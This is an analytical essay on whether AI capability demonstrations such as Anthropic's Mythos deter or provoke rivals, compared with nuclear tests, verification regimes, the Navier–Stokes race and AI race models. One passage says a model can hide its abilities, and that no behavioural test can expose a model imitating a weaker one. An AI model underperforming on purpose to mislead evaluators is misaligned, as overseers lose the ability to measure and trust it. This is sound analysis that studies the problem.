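In *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, Krishnan (2026) argues that Mythos was Anthropic's "nuclear moment". Krishnan, an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve who studies AI-assisted hacking at Harvard, is comparing the power to coerce, not the number of people that software flaws and nuclear weapons can kill. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the whole country with ruin. Nuclear weapons removed that step, and Krishnan thinks models like Mythos could give almost anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have.

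If Krishnan is right, Mythos makes deterrence harder. American cyber strategy assumes that the main opponents are states, and that the United States can restrain them partly by breaking into their networks, just as they break into American ones. A criminal gang with a capable model may have no known location and no network worth attacking. Krishnan also cites Anthropic's estimate that others would have equivalent models within 6 to 18 months. A threat based on Mythos would then not last long, and any state that made one would soon face the same threat.

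AI demonstrations also differ from nuclear tests because disclosing a software flaw can make it useless to an attacker. A missile still works after an enemy has seen a photograph of it, but the three flaws Anthropic made public as examples were harmless by the time anyone read about them. An attacker therefore has reason to keep the flaws it finds secret, as Green and Long's theory of secret capabilities would suggest, but then it can't say what will fail or where when it makes a threat.

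Repairs are slow, however, and most of the flaws remained secret. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, examined Anthropic's records about five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, 202 had a confirmed fix, which is less than 1% and about the same share that Krishnan gave in April. Anthropic had reported another 2,096 to the software's maintainers but had no confirmation of a fix. A model like Mythos could therefore leave its owner with a large stock of usable flaws for months. The total overstates the number of weapons, since Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of the findings and many flaws would do little damage to a country.

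A rival would also have to work out who was threatening it. Anthropic is a company and cannot order an attack on behalf of the United States. It had discussed the model's offensive abilities with American officials, and it argued in its announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. But shortly before the announcement, it had been in a public dispute with the Department of War. Lonergan warns that governments will depend on private companies to deter rivals with AI, and that the companies may want different things. A foreign government could believe every test result and still not know whether American forces could use the model in a crisis.

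Most importantly, nobody attached a threat to the Mythos demonstration. Anthropic didn't name an act it wanted China to avoid or a punishment that would follow. Its stated purpose was to help defenders repair their software, which would hardly threaten a country that didn't plan to attack that software. Mythos is therefore close to the third row of the table, where a demonstration can fully convince a rival without leading it to expect worse consequences for acting.

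None of the Chinese reactions described above mentions a plan that China should drop because of Mythos. They recommend repairing software, developing Chinese technology or building an equivalent weapon. In *The global AI threat has arrived* (2026), Angela Zhang, a legal scholar at a research institute in Hong Kong, treats the spread of such models as a danger to every country and calls for talks and cooperation between the United States and China. That is a kind of restraint, but it comes from a shared fear of attackers, not of American punishment. Chinese companies also kept distilling Claude on a huge scale that summer.

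Mythos may have deterred someone even though no government has said so, because a government that had quietly cancelled a cyberattack would have good reason not to admit it. The public reactions come from analysts and businesspeople, and Chinese generals may see things differently. Showing that Mythos deterred an attack would take something like a leaked document or an unexplained fall in Chinese attacks on the software it helped to protect. Even a fall in attacks might mean only that the software had become harder to break into.

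### Nuclear tests during the Cuban crisis

Nuclear tests do not necessarily deter anyone either. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and both countries kept testing throughout. International Policy Digest's *No, the United States Does Not Need to Test its Nukes* argues that the tests made hardly any difference. President Kennedy's advisers seldom discussed the American tests as a way of showing resolve and took little interest in the Soviet ones.

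The article counts two Soviet tests during the thirteen days of the crisis, from 16 to 28 October, but there were seven. Two took place on 22 October, the day Kennedy revealed the missiles on television. One was an 8.2-megaton bomb dropped over the Arctic, and the other was a warhead that exploded in space above Kazakhstan and damaged power cables and telephone lines. The Soviet Union carried out three more on 28 October, the day it agreed to withdraw. The United States dropped bombs of 1.6 megatons and 800 kilotons over the Pacific on 18 and 27 October. The higher count strengthens the article's argument, since even more explosions apparently failed to influence the crisis.

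The tests had so little influence partly because neither side doubted that the other's weapons worked. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimates that the United States had about 26,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300. If someone was already 99.9% sure that an enemy could build a working bomb, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 950 would make them 99.9999% sure, but it would raise the expected harm by only about 0.1%. Both countries had also started their test series months before the crisis and would presumably have carried out many of the same tests without it, so the explosions revealed little about what either would risk in Cuba.

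Kennedy's speech came much closer to meeting the requirements of deterrence. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and would respond with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, therefore knew which act would bring punishment, who would suffer it and how severe it would be. According to Norris, Khrushchev had authorised his commander in Cuba to use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion if contact with Moscow failed, and cancelled that authority after the speech. Historians disagree about whether he had ever given it. If he had, the cancellation is evidence that a rival held back, and there is no such evidence in the case of Mythos.

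Even so, the threat was only part of what ended the crisis. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He was also trying to make Khrushchev reverse a move he had already made. Scholars call this compellence and usually consider it harder than deterrence. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) describes a sharp split between scholars who think nuclear superiority helps a state win such disputes and those who think it provides almost no leverage.

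Some evidence suggests that whether a demonstration deters depends on the opponent. The political scientist Kyungwon Suh collected cases in which states sent signals during crises by, for example, moving nuclear-capable forces or raising their alert level. These signals improved a state's chances against some opponents without nuclear weapons, but reduced them against opponents with superior nuclear forces. Such signals differ from tests and are closer to what a state would do to show resolve.

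The Cuban case is a weaker objection when the tester is a new nuclear power. When North Korea first tested, other governments had real doubts about whether it could build a bomb, and the International Policy Digest article accepts that its tests were meant to remove them. A first test can move a rival's belief from well below the threshold to well above it, and the harm the rival then believes possible is enormous. An AI demonstration might shift belief as much, as Mythos apparently did for many Chinese readers, but the harm it implies is smaller and much less certain.

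In October 1962, the Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba could not deter an American invasion because the people planning it did not know the warheads were there. A Soviet ship had delivered 90 of them on 4 October, and more arrived on the 23rd. American officials did not believe that the warheads for the missiles had arrived, and had no idea that there were also short-range nuclear weapons on the island. They were preparing to invade on 28 October if Khrushchev refused to back down. Proof that the warheads were there would probably have affected American plans more than any of that month's nuclear tests.

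## Why showing strength cannot show restraint

A government watching a rival's AI programme can badly underestimate it, as American officials underestimated the Soviet forces in Cuba. A successful demonstration shows that a developer can do at least that much, but does not rule out a better system. A state can therefore look strong by showing its best system, but to look harmless it has to convince others that it is not hiding a more capable one.

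### Lower and upper bounds

A model that solves 40 out of 100 problems under fair conditions can solve at least 40, and it might solve 70 with better instructions, more computing time or extra software. Researchers call drawing out a model's abilities in this way elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR research in which, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation affected the results much more than differences between model versions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats even a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound, since someone with better tools may get more out of the same model.

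A model can also hide what it can do, much as a strong weightlifter can pretend to struggle with 50 kilograms. Pretending to be stronger is much harder. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no test of behaviour alone can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

Developers can more easily hide a whole model by not releasing it, and they openly say they have done so. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, notes that Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, the model it withheld. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's programming tool Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that Astra let the team bring some of its plans forward by six months. A rival that judged OpenAI only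 by its public products that summer would have underestimated it.

A modest public model is therefore weak evidence that its developer has nothing much stronger. Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival has a much stronger secret model at 40%. A rival with such a model might still show only a modest one 80% of the time, and a rival without one would always do so. After seeing the modest model, the government should lower its estimate only to about 35%.

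### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A developer that cannot prove it lacks a capability has to convince rivals that it will not use that capability against them. States find this difficult even without AI. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that an honest threat often requires less sacrifice than an honest gesture of peace. A leader who publicly promises to fight for a territory loses nothing if the promise is sincere, but risks humiliation if it is a bluff. A country that scraps half its missiles, however, becomes more vulnerable to the rival it wants to reassure and to everyone else. Even a peaceful government will therefore prefer small gestures, which a hostile government can copy without giving up much.

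Promises of restraint also bind leaders less than threats do. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they have less reason to punish one who breaks a promise to an adversary. In experiments that Yoder cites, the penalty for breaking such promises was either weaker than the penalty for backing down from threats or absent.

A country that is growing stronger also has trouble proving its restraint, because a hostile one would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. In the early 2000s, American observers struggled to tell whether China cooperated with international institutions because it accepted them or because a confrontation would have threatened its growth. A rising country's threats are easier to believe than its reassurances, since a country willing to fight now will probably be more willing once it is stronger.

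Observers may also misread what a country wants. China could be claiming islands in the South China Sea for their natural resources, for national identity or to control shipping, and the United States cares far more about shipping than about the islands. A hostile state has an incentive to say it has the least threatening motive, as Nazi Germany did when it described its expansion as reunifying Germans. Anthropic said that Mythos would help defenders, but Chinese officials could not tell from this whether American hackers would use it too.

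### Proposals for credible restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers an extreme case in which AI gives the United States a lasting ability to get its way against any rival. According to the paper, this is probably not possible, but a government that feared this outcome might attack first. The paper discusses how the United States could convince such governments that it would not use AI to threaten their survival.

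Spending a lot of money would not be enough to show restraint. Suppose the rival will attack unless it sees an expensive gesture, and the war would cost the United States 20. A peaceful American government would pay up to 20 for the gesture. An aggressive one that also expected to gain 100 by dominating the rival later would pay up to 120, so it could match any gesture a peaceful one would make.

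A penalty that the United States would suffer only if it broke its promise could work better. If the penalty were above 100, even an aggressive government would be better off keeping the promise. The rival still would not know which kind of government it faced, but that would matter much less.

The paper's main proposals range from ordinary diplomacy to technology that does not yet exist.

| Proposal | What would make it credible | Main weakness |
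|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular diplomacy | Breaking them would damage the country's reputation | A dominant country might not care |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | Their past statements and decisions | People change, and so do governments |
| Telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Public rules for changing the instructions, with audits | Developers cannot yet make models obey reliably |
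| Chips that prevent certain dangerous abilities | The hardware would enforce the limit | The technology may take several years |
| More control by Congress over secret weapons and first strikes | A president who ignored Congress would pay a political price | Congress might not object to a successful attack |
| Keeping American AI chips in another country | That country could seize or destroy them | The United States might take them back by force |
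| Weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | Rivals could inspect them | Either side might deceive the sensors |
| Automatic damage to key American assets after a first strike | No American official could cancel it | A false alarm could trigger it |

American companies could still use chips kept abroad by accessing them remotely, so the arrangement is more practical than it sounds. But a penalty that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Intentions can also change, so a later government might not keep a promise that an earlier one made sincerely.

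A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret AI systems outside these limits. The paper suggests that this might require tracking large amounts of computing across the country. Even a system that refused to design weapons might invent something others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without those limits.

Some attempts at reassurance could suggest new strength. According to the paper, if the Pentagon rewrote its rules on autonomous weapons to promise restraint, other governments might conclude that it knew of new AI capabilities.

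The paper gives more reason for hope when a rival is unsure what AI can do. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by attacking now and 100 if the United States later destroyed it. The rival would attack if it thought the risk of destruction was above 20%. If it were certain that the United States would gain the power to destroy it, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of abuse was below 20%. But if it saw a 50% chance that such power was possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, it could think abuse almost 80% likely and still hold back, so modest measures might be enough to prevent an attack.

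CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023) suggests signals of intent that governments could send sooner, using the four kinds of cost that Quek described:

- Governments can tie their hands with public policy statements, votes in international bodies and commitments to test their models.
- They can sink costs in licensing systems or facilities for testing AI.
- Instalment costs include continuing verification of AI systems and keeping account of the chips in data centres.
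- Reducible costs include investing in models whose workings people can understand more easily.

A rival would learn most from the accounts of chips, because these could expose hidden computing capacity. Testing facilities are weaker evidence of restraint, since an aggressive government also wants reliable AI.

The brief also considers signals from companies, including Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Anthropic waited until a competitor had a similar product, to show that it would not cut corners in a race. The delay was some evidence of caution, because Anthropic gave up an early chance to win customers. But it also showed that a company's public products can lag well behind what it has built. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments.

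A company's restraint may not reassure a foreign government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way will want to know what Washington would do with a model, whatever the developer promises.

### What nuclear inspectors could count

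Nuclear arms control was easier because it dealt mostly with objects and events that people could count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes treaties that track nuclear material, limit the number of ready-to-use weapons or ban explosions. A country cannot make more bombs than its stock of material allows, so the stock gives inspectors an upper bound on its arsenal even if the country hides its intentions.

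Inspectors still had to find all the material. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which focused on its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system considerably. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of each type of system, although a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in that record.

The superpowers also had to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). More inspections would have given more assurance, but also more opportunities for spying.

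The proposed numbers of inspections, three and seven, did not come from a scientific calculation. Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained events in a year, one of which was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. Other intelligence would help them choose better, but neither number of inspections could rule out cheating. Daley concludes that each government was making a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could tolerate.

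Science narrowed the argument over inspections. The United States asked for up to 20 in 1961, then lowered the number partly because detection had improved. But opponents of a ban could still argue that a cheater might muffle an explosion in a large cavity, and supporters could reply that this would be hard. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, the kind that had required inspections.

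Daley expects similar disputes over AI. In one possible agreement, the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computing. To check this, inspectors might need records that also revealed how a laboratory worked or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. If a country restricted access to protect those secrets, its rival would have more doubts and demand more access. Better training methods could also allow a laboratory to stay below the threshold while producing a model that the agreement was meant to cover.

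Baker is more optimistic, arguing that AI verification would be no harder than problems nuclear negotiators had already solved, if governments prepared by developing inspections that protect secrets and starting with a limited system. But that conclusion applies to training on huge numbers of specialised chips, so it is less reassuring now that a fairly small site can train an advanced model.

### When openness can reassure

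Openness could reassure a government that fears a rival's hidden lead, and AI companies have begun to disclose more. In September 2026, *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), called for international coordination on AI. Two months later Pachocki published the record of OpenAI's pretraining loss, and Kaplan then published Anthropic's. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

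*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for AI laws and the steps Anthropic was already taking. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit and outside evaluators with employee-like access among these principles. Anthropic plans to let in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

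Such evaluators could reassure a rival more than a published test score could, because they might notice a model that the company had not mentioned. Releasing a model's weights removes the developer's advantage from owning that model, since rivals can run it themselves, but the developer may still have a better one. Openness can rule out a hidden lead only if outsiders have a complete account of what the developer has and the rival trusts whoever checks it.

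Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything they do with their computers. In their example, a company that normally spends 66% of its computing on making AI more capable cuts this to 20% during a slowdown. They think companies could cheat too easily under the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which would be small enough to confirm such a large change.

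The audit would not be accurate enough to rule out one secret model. If its 6% error applies to all computing, it would equal about $600 million of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly six times the estimated cost of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The audit could reassure a rival that worried about the overall pace of research, but not one that feared a single powerful model.

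Openness also works better when no country has a large lead. Daley thinks countries might agree to warn each other about large training runs if none of them expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Accurate information could reassure two countries that are almost level, but if one is far ahead, it would confirm the other's fears, and the leader would have little reason to share it.

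## Why a weak signal can still provoke a rival

A government may react to a rival's lead long before it is sure the lead exists. If responding would require little sacrifice and falling behind would be disastrous, even a small chance that the rival has a dangerous capability can justify a response. A demonstration can therefore be too weak to deter a government but still provoke it into speeding up its own AI work, arming or attacking.

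### When answering is worthwhile

Suppose that ignoring a real capability would cost a state 100, and that answering it, for instance by expanding its own research, would cost 5. The state should answer if

belief in the capability × 100 > 5

or in other words if it is more than 5% sure. In the earlier deterrence example, a rival held back only if it was more than 60% sure. A rival that is 43% sure is well above the first threshold and below the second, so it will speed up its own programme and also go ahead with whatever the demonstration might have discouraged.

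A nuclear test that leaves observers 99.6% sure can deter and provoke at the same time. The 1949 Soviet test gave American leaders a new reason to fear war, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

A demonstration changes the decision only if the observer was below 5% beforehand. The government in the opening example was already 20% sure, so by this arithmetic it should have responded before the demonstration. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the decision only for observers who start between about 1.7% and 5%, while a ratio of 950 does so for anyone who starts between about 0.006% and 5%. Strong evidence can therefore provoke many more observers. But governments do not act on every danger they consider 20% likely, and a striking demonstration may get officials to act on a suspicion they already had.

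The 5% threshold also depends on several assumptions:

- The answer works completely. If it would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the state would need to be 50% sure.
- The rival does not respond in turn. If answering set off a race that cost another 25, the threshold would be 30%.
- The answer is useless if the capability is not real. A new data centre would earn money either way, which lowers the threshold.
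- The state cannot wait. If better evidence will arrive next month and a month's delay costs little, it should usually wait.

The cost of responding may matter more than the quality of the evidence. A country that has to build reactors before it can respond to a nuclear test might face a cost of 50, and a belief of 43% would then not be enough to justify responding. An AI company that already has the chips and a good model can respond for much less.

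Ding derives a similar threshold for a laboratory deciding whether to speed up after a competitor publishes a safety warning. The belief it needs that the competitor is advanced is

(cost of speeding up + added accident risk − gain if the competitor is less advanced) ÷ (gain if it is advanced − gain if it is less advanced)

With gains of 100 and 0, a cost of 5 and no added risk, the threshold is again 5%. But the warning also confirms a danger that could harm both laboratories. If that adds 10 to the expected cost of rushing, the threshold rises to 15%. The formula assumes the laboratory could still catch up. If the competitor's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage investment.

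In Ding's model, the competitor often speeds up after some warnings but not others. If it responded to every warning, many advanced laboratories would keep quiet, and the remaining warnings would not be worth responding to. A government that pays laboratories to publish can therefore make the competitor speed up more often. While the competitor responds only some of the time, doubling a laboratory's return from publishing doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the competitor speed up, so acceleration becomes four times as common. The competitor's belief after a warning stays exactly at the threshold for speeding up, so someone who studied only the published warnings would miss the change.

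### A rumour about a million-dollar problem

Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is much better evidence that a rumour about mathematics provoked OpenAI in September 2026.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

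Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent most of a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who later announced the Riemann proof. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the two used Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They showed that speeds can become infinite in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but they had not solved the prize problem.

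On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes its response. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and the model was already performing far better than its predecessors. OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they do not.

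Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, so OpenAI must have begun within about a day of hearing the rumour. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, and OpenAI published the result on 8 September.

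Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison calculates that the agents' output on all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

Suppose losing the race for such a famous result would have cost OpenAI an invented figure of $100 million in reputation and sales. A $5 million effort that was sure to succeed would then have been worthwhile if the rumour had more than a 5% chance of being true. The effort could have failed, which raises that threshold, but it was also a useful test of the new model whether or not the rumour was true, which lowers it.

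OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the rumour was the trigger, writing that "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. This is unusually direct evidence of provocation, since companies seldom admit reacting to a competitor. But OpenAI also gives the new model's sudden improvement as a reason, and it would probably have tried the prize problems eventually, so the rumour mainly explains why it tried them that week.

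### What Buckmaster disputes

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned more than the rumour. By his account, as reported by Scientific American, OpenAI apparently already had a team working on the problem and, after hearing about the pair's work, focused on a method called forcing. Forcing means adding a carefully chosen outside force to the fluid, and few mathematicians were trying it.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. Altman said the two approaches appeared different, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to the pair's, though it solved the Euler problem by quite different means.

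The similarity is only weak evidence that somebody passed on the idea. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had spent years developing the method. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they might well have found that work themselves.

Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

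The two sides also disagree about human help. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge in a message that the model had produced its proof "with very little human input", and Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI itself says its staff picked easier problems to try, decided when to move the agents and combined the groups' findings, which is a good deal of management even if no human supplied a mathematical idea.

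They also quarrelled over credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck says he never tried to take away credit for Alpöge's own work, and that they were discussing who might write a new version of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career by going public with accusations. TNW could not verify either side's account of these private conversations.

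The rumour made Buckmaster and Alpöge hurry too. They had planned to spend longer making their AI-written proofs readable, but published just before midnight on 7 September after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and called one of them "AI slop".

Willison compares the episode with computer security, where a rumour alone of a flaw in a program can now lead someone to send AI agents to look for it. In both cases, the rumour contains hardly any technical information but makes an expensive search look more likely to succeed.

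OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, and states may behave differently. OpenAI already had the model and the computers, needed nobody's permission, and risked only money and embarrassment. A government usually has to find a budget and persuade several agencies, though it may take a small risk more seriously if its survival is at stake. This episode is also well known because the search succeeded. Companies may chase many false rumours, and outsiders would seldom hear about it.

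### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

It is harder to show that a demonstration provoked a government. Commentators often call such an event a "Sputnik moment", after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the launch surprised American officials and led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed satellite project. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. It could do so only because its engineers had been working on rockets and satellites for years, so even the original Sputnik moment mostly sped up existing work.

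In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. The match was strong evidence of AlphaGo's ability, because the games were live and the company could not have hidden a defeat, but it was much weaker evidence of anything that would help a country win a war. In July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

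Some evidence links the two events. The New York Times reported that month that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI thought the match had profoundly affected politicians. In his book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studies the Chinese military, found that Chinese strategists saw the match as a sign that AI could help commanders make decisions.

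But China had started to promote AI before the match. In July 2015, the government named it a priority of its "Internet Plus" programme, which aimed to bring digital technology into other industries. A three-year plan for AI followed in May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, so officials had probably been preparing it for some time. The American government published an AI strategy that October, which gave Chinese planners another reason to act.

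AlphaGo therefore probably led Chinese leaders to give AI more attention and spend more on it sooner, but China would very likely have had a national AI plan anyway. The professors' testimony is useful because they had spoken to officials, but they had a reason to emphasise a foreign threat if they wanted more funding for their field.

### DeepSeek-R1 and American policy

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and President Trump called the Chinese model a "wake-up call" for American industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Anyone could download R1, so its abilities were not seriously in doubt. Investors reacted mainly to its low reported development cost, which was much harder for outsiders to check.

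Several American measures followed, but they were not all responses to R1.

| American measure in 2025 | Date | Link to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| White House announcement of Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | 21 January | Very weak, because R1 had come out only the day before |
| Executive order calling for a new AI action plan | 23 January | Weak, because Trump had already promised to replace President Biden's AI policy |
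| Bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices | From late January | Direct, because the bans named DeepSeek |
| Licence requirement for selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China | April | Plausible, because officials reportedly discussed it soon after the market fell, but Biden's officials had considered it too |

The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so the H20 rule extended an existing policy. In July the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the chips again, so if R1 did persuade officials to tighten the rule, the effect was brief.

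It is also hard to tell how much R1 affected OpenAI's release schedule. Altman wrote after R1's release that "we will pull up some releases", which suggests that competition made the company move faster. But its next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, as OpenAI had planned in December. Someone who knew only the dates might have mistaken it for a response to DeepSeek.

Chinese officials object to the Cold War thinking behind phrases such as "Sputnik moment" and regularly accuse the United States of a "Cold War mentality". When governments began to ban DeepSeek from official devices, China's foreign ministry complained that they were politicising trade and technology. The comparison is also misleading because the Soviet government launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead, whereas DeepSeek is a private company that let its competitors download its R1 model.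 Officials who think of R1 as another Sputnik may be more willing to treat a company's product as a hostile act by a state.

### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

If a demonstration makes competitors hurry, they may also take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so

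score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 70% and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's choice depends on its lead over the team in second place:

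winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe.

The next table uses the model's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in two races between two teams.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
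|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both races, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. In the first race, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong team will also cut corners if the other is close behind. The second race, with less enmity and less difference in skill, shows that public information can sometimes be safer.

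Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck. In their version, two states compete, and a state's chance of winning is

e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> ÷ (e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>mk<sub>2</sub></sup>)

where k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are the two states' scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 98% chance if m is 20. When small leads are decisive, a state gains a lot by cutting corners, so the race is usually more dangerous.

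Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when luck matters so little that small leads are highly decisive. In one set of calculations with high enmity, this happens when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, rises above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. Below it, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this reduces the danger more than discovering a narrow gap increases it.

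Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Soviet boasts about long-range missiles. In 1957, Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the race and make concessions. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the Americans responded by building faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

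Khrushchev's boasts were little more than talk, so they are a good example of weak evidence provoking a state. But they were not the only cause of the American response, because Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets were powerful, and the United States had already made long-range missiles a top priority in 1955.

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy helped avoid a race. But few of its neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known, so the case is fairly weak evidence that secrecy prevents races.

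Neither model includes misleading or partly convincing demonstrations. A team knows either its rival's exact capability or only the range it was drawn from, and it cannot choose what to reveal. Teams also cannot wait for better evidence. The models are more useful for showing that governments need to find out how close they are to each other and how much a small lead matters.

American and Chinese developers are close enough that better information could encourage both to cut corners. But they have repeatedly matched each other within months, which suggests that a small lead is not yet decisive and favours openness. A small lead could become decisive if the leading developer used AI to speed up its research so much that nobody could catch up.

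### When suspicion leads to sabotage

A state that doubts it can catch up might attack its rival's programme instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal that Arnold criticised. The paper argues that an AI far more capable than any human would endanger other states whether its developer kept control of it or lost it, so they would disable the project rather than wait.

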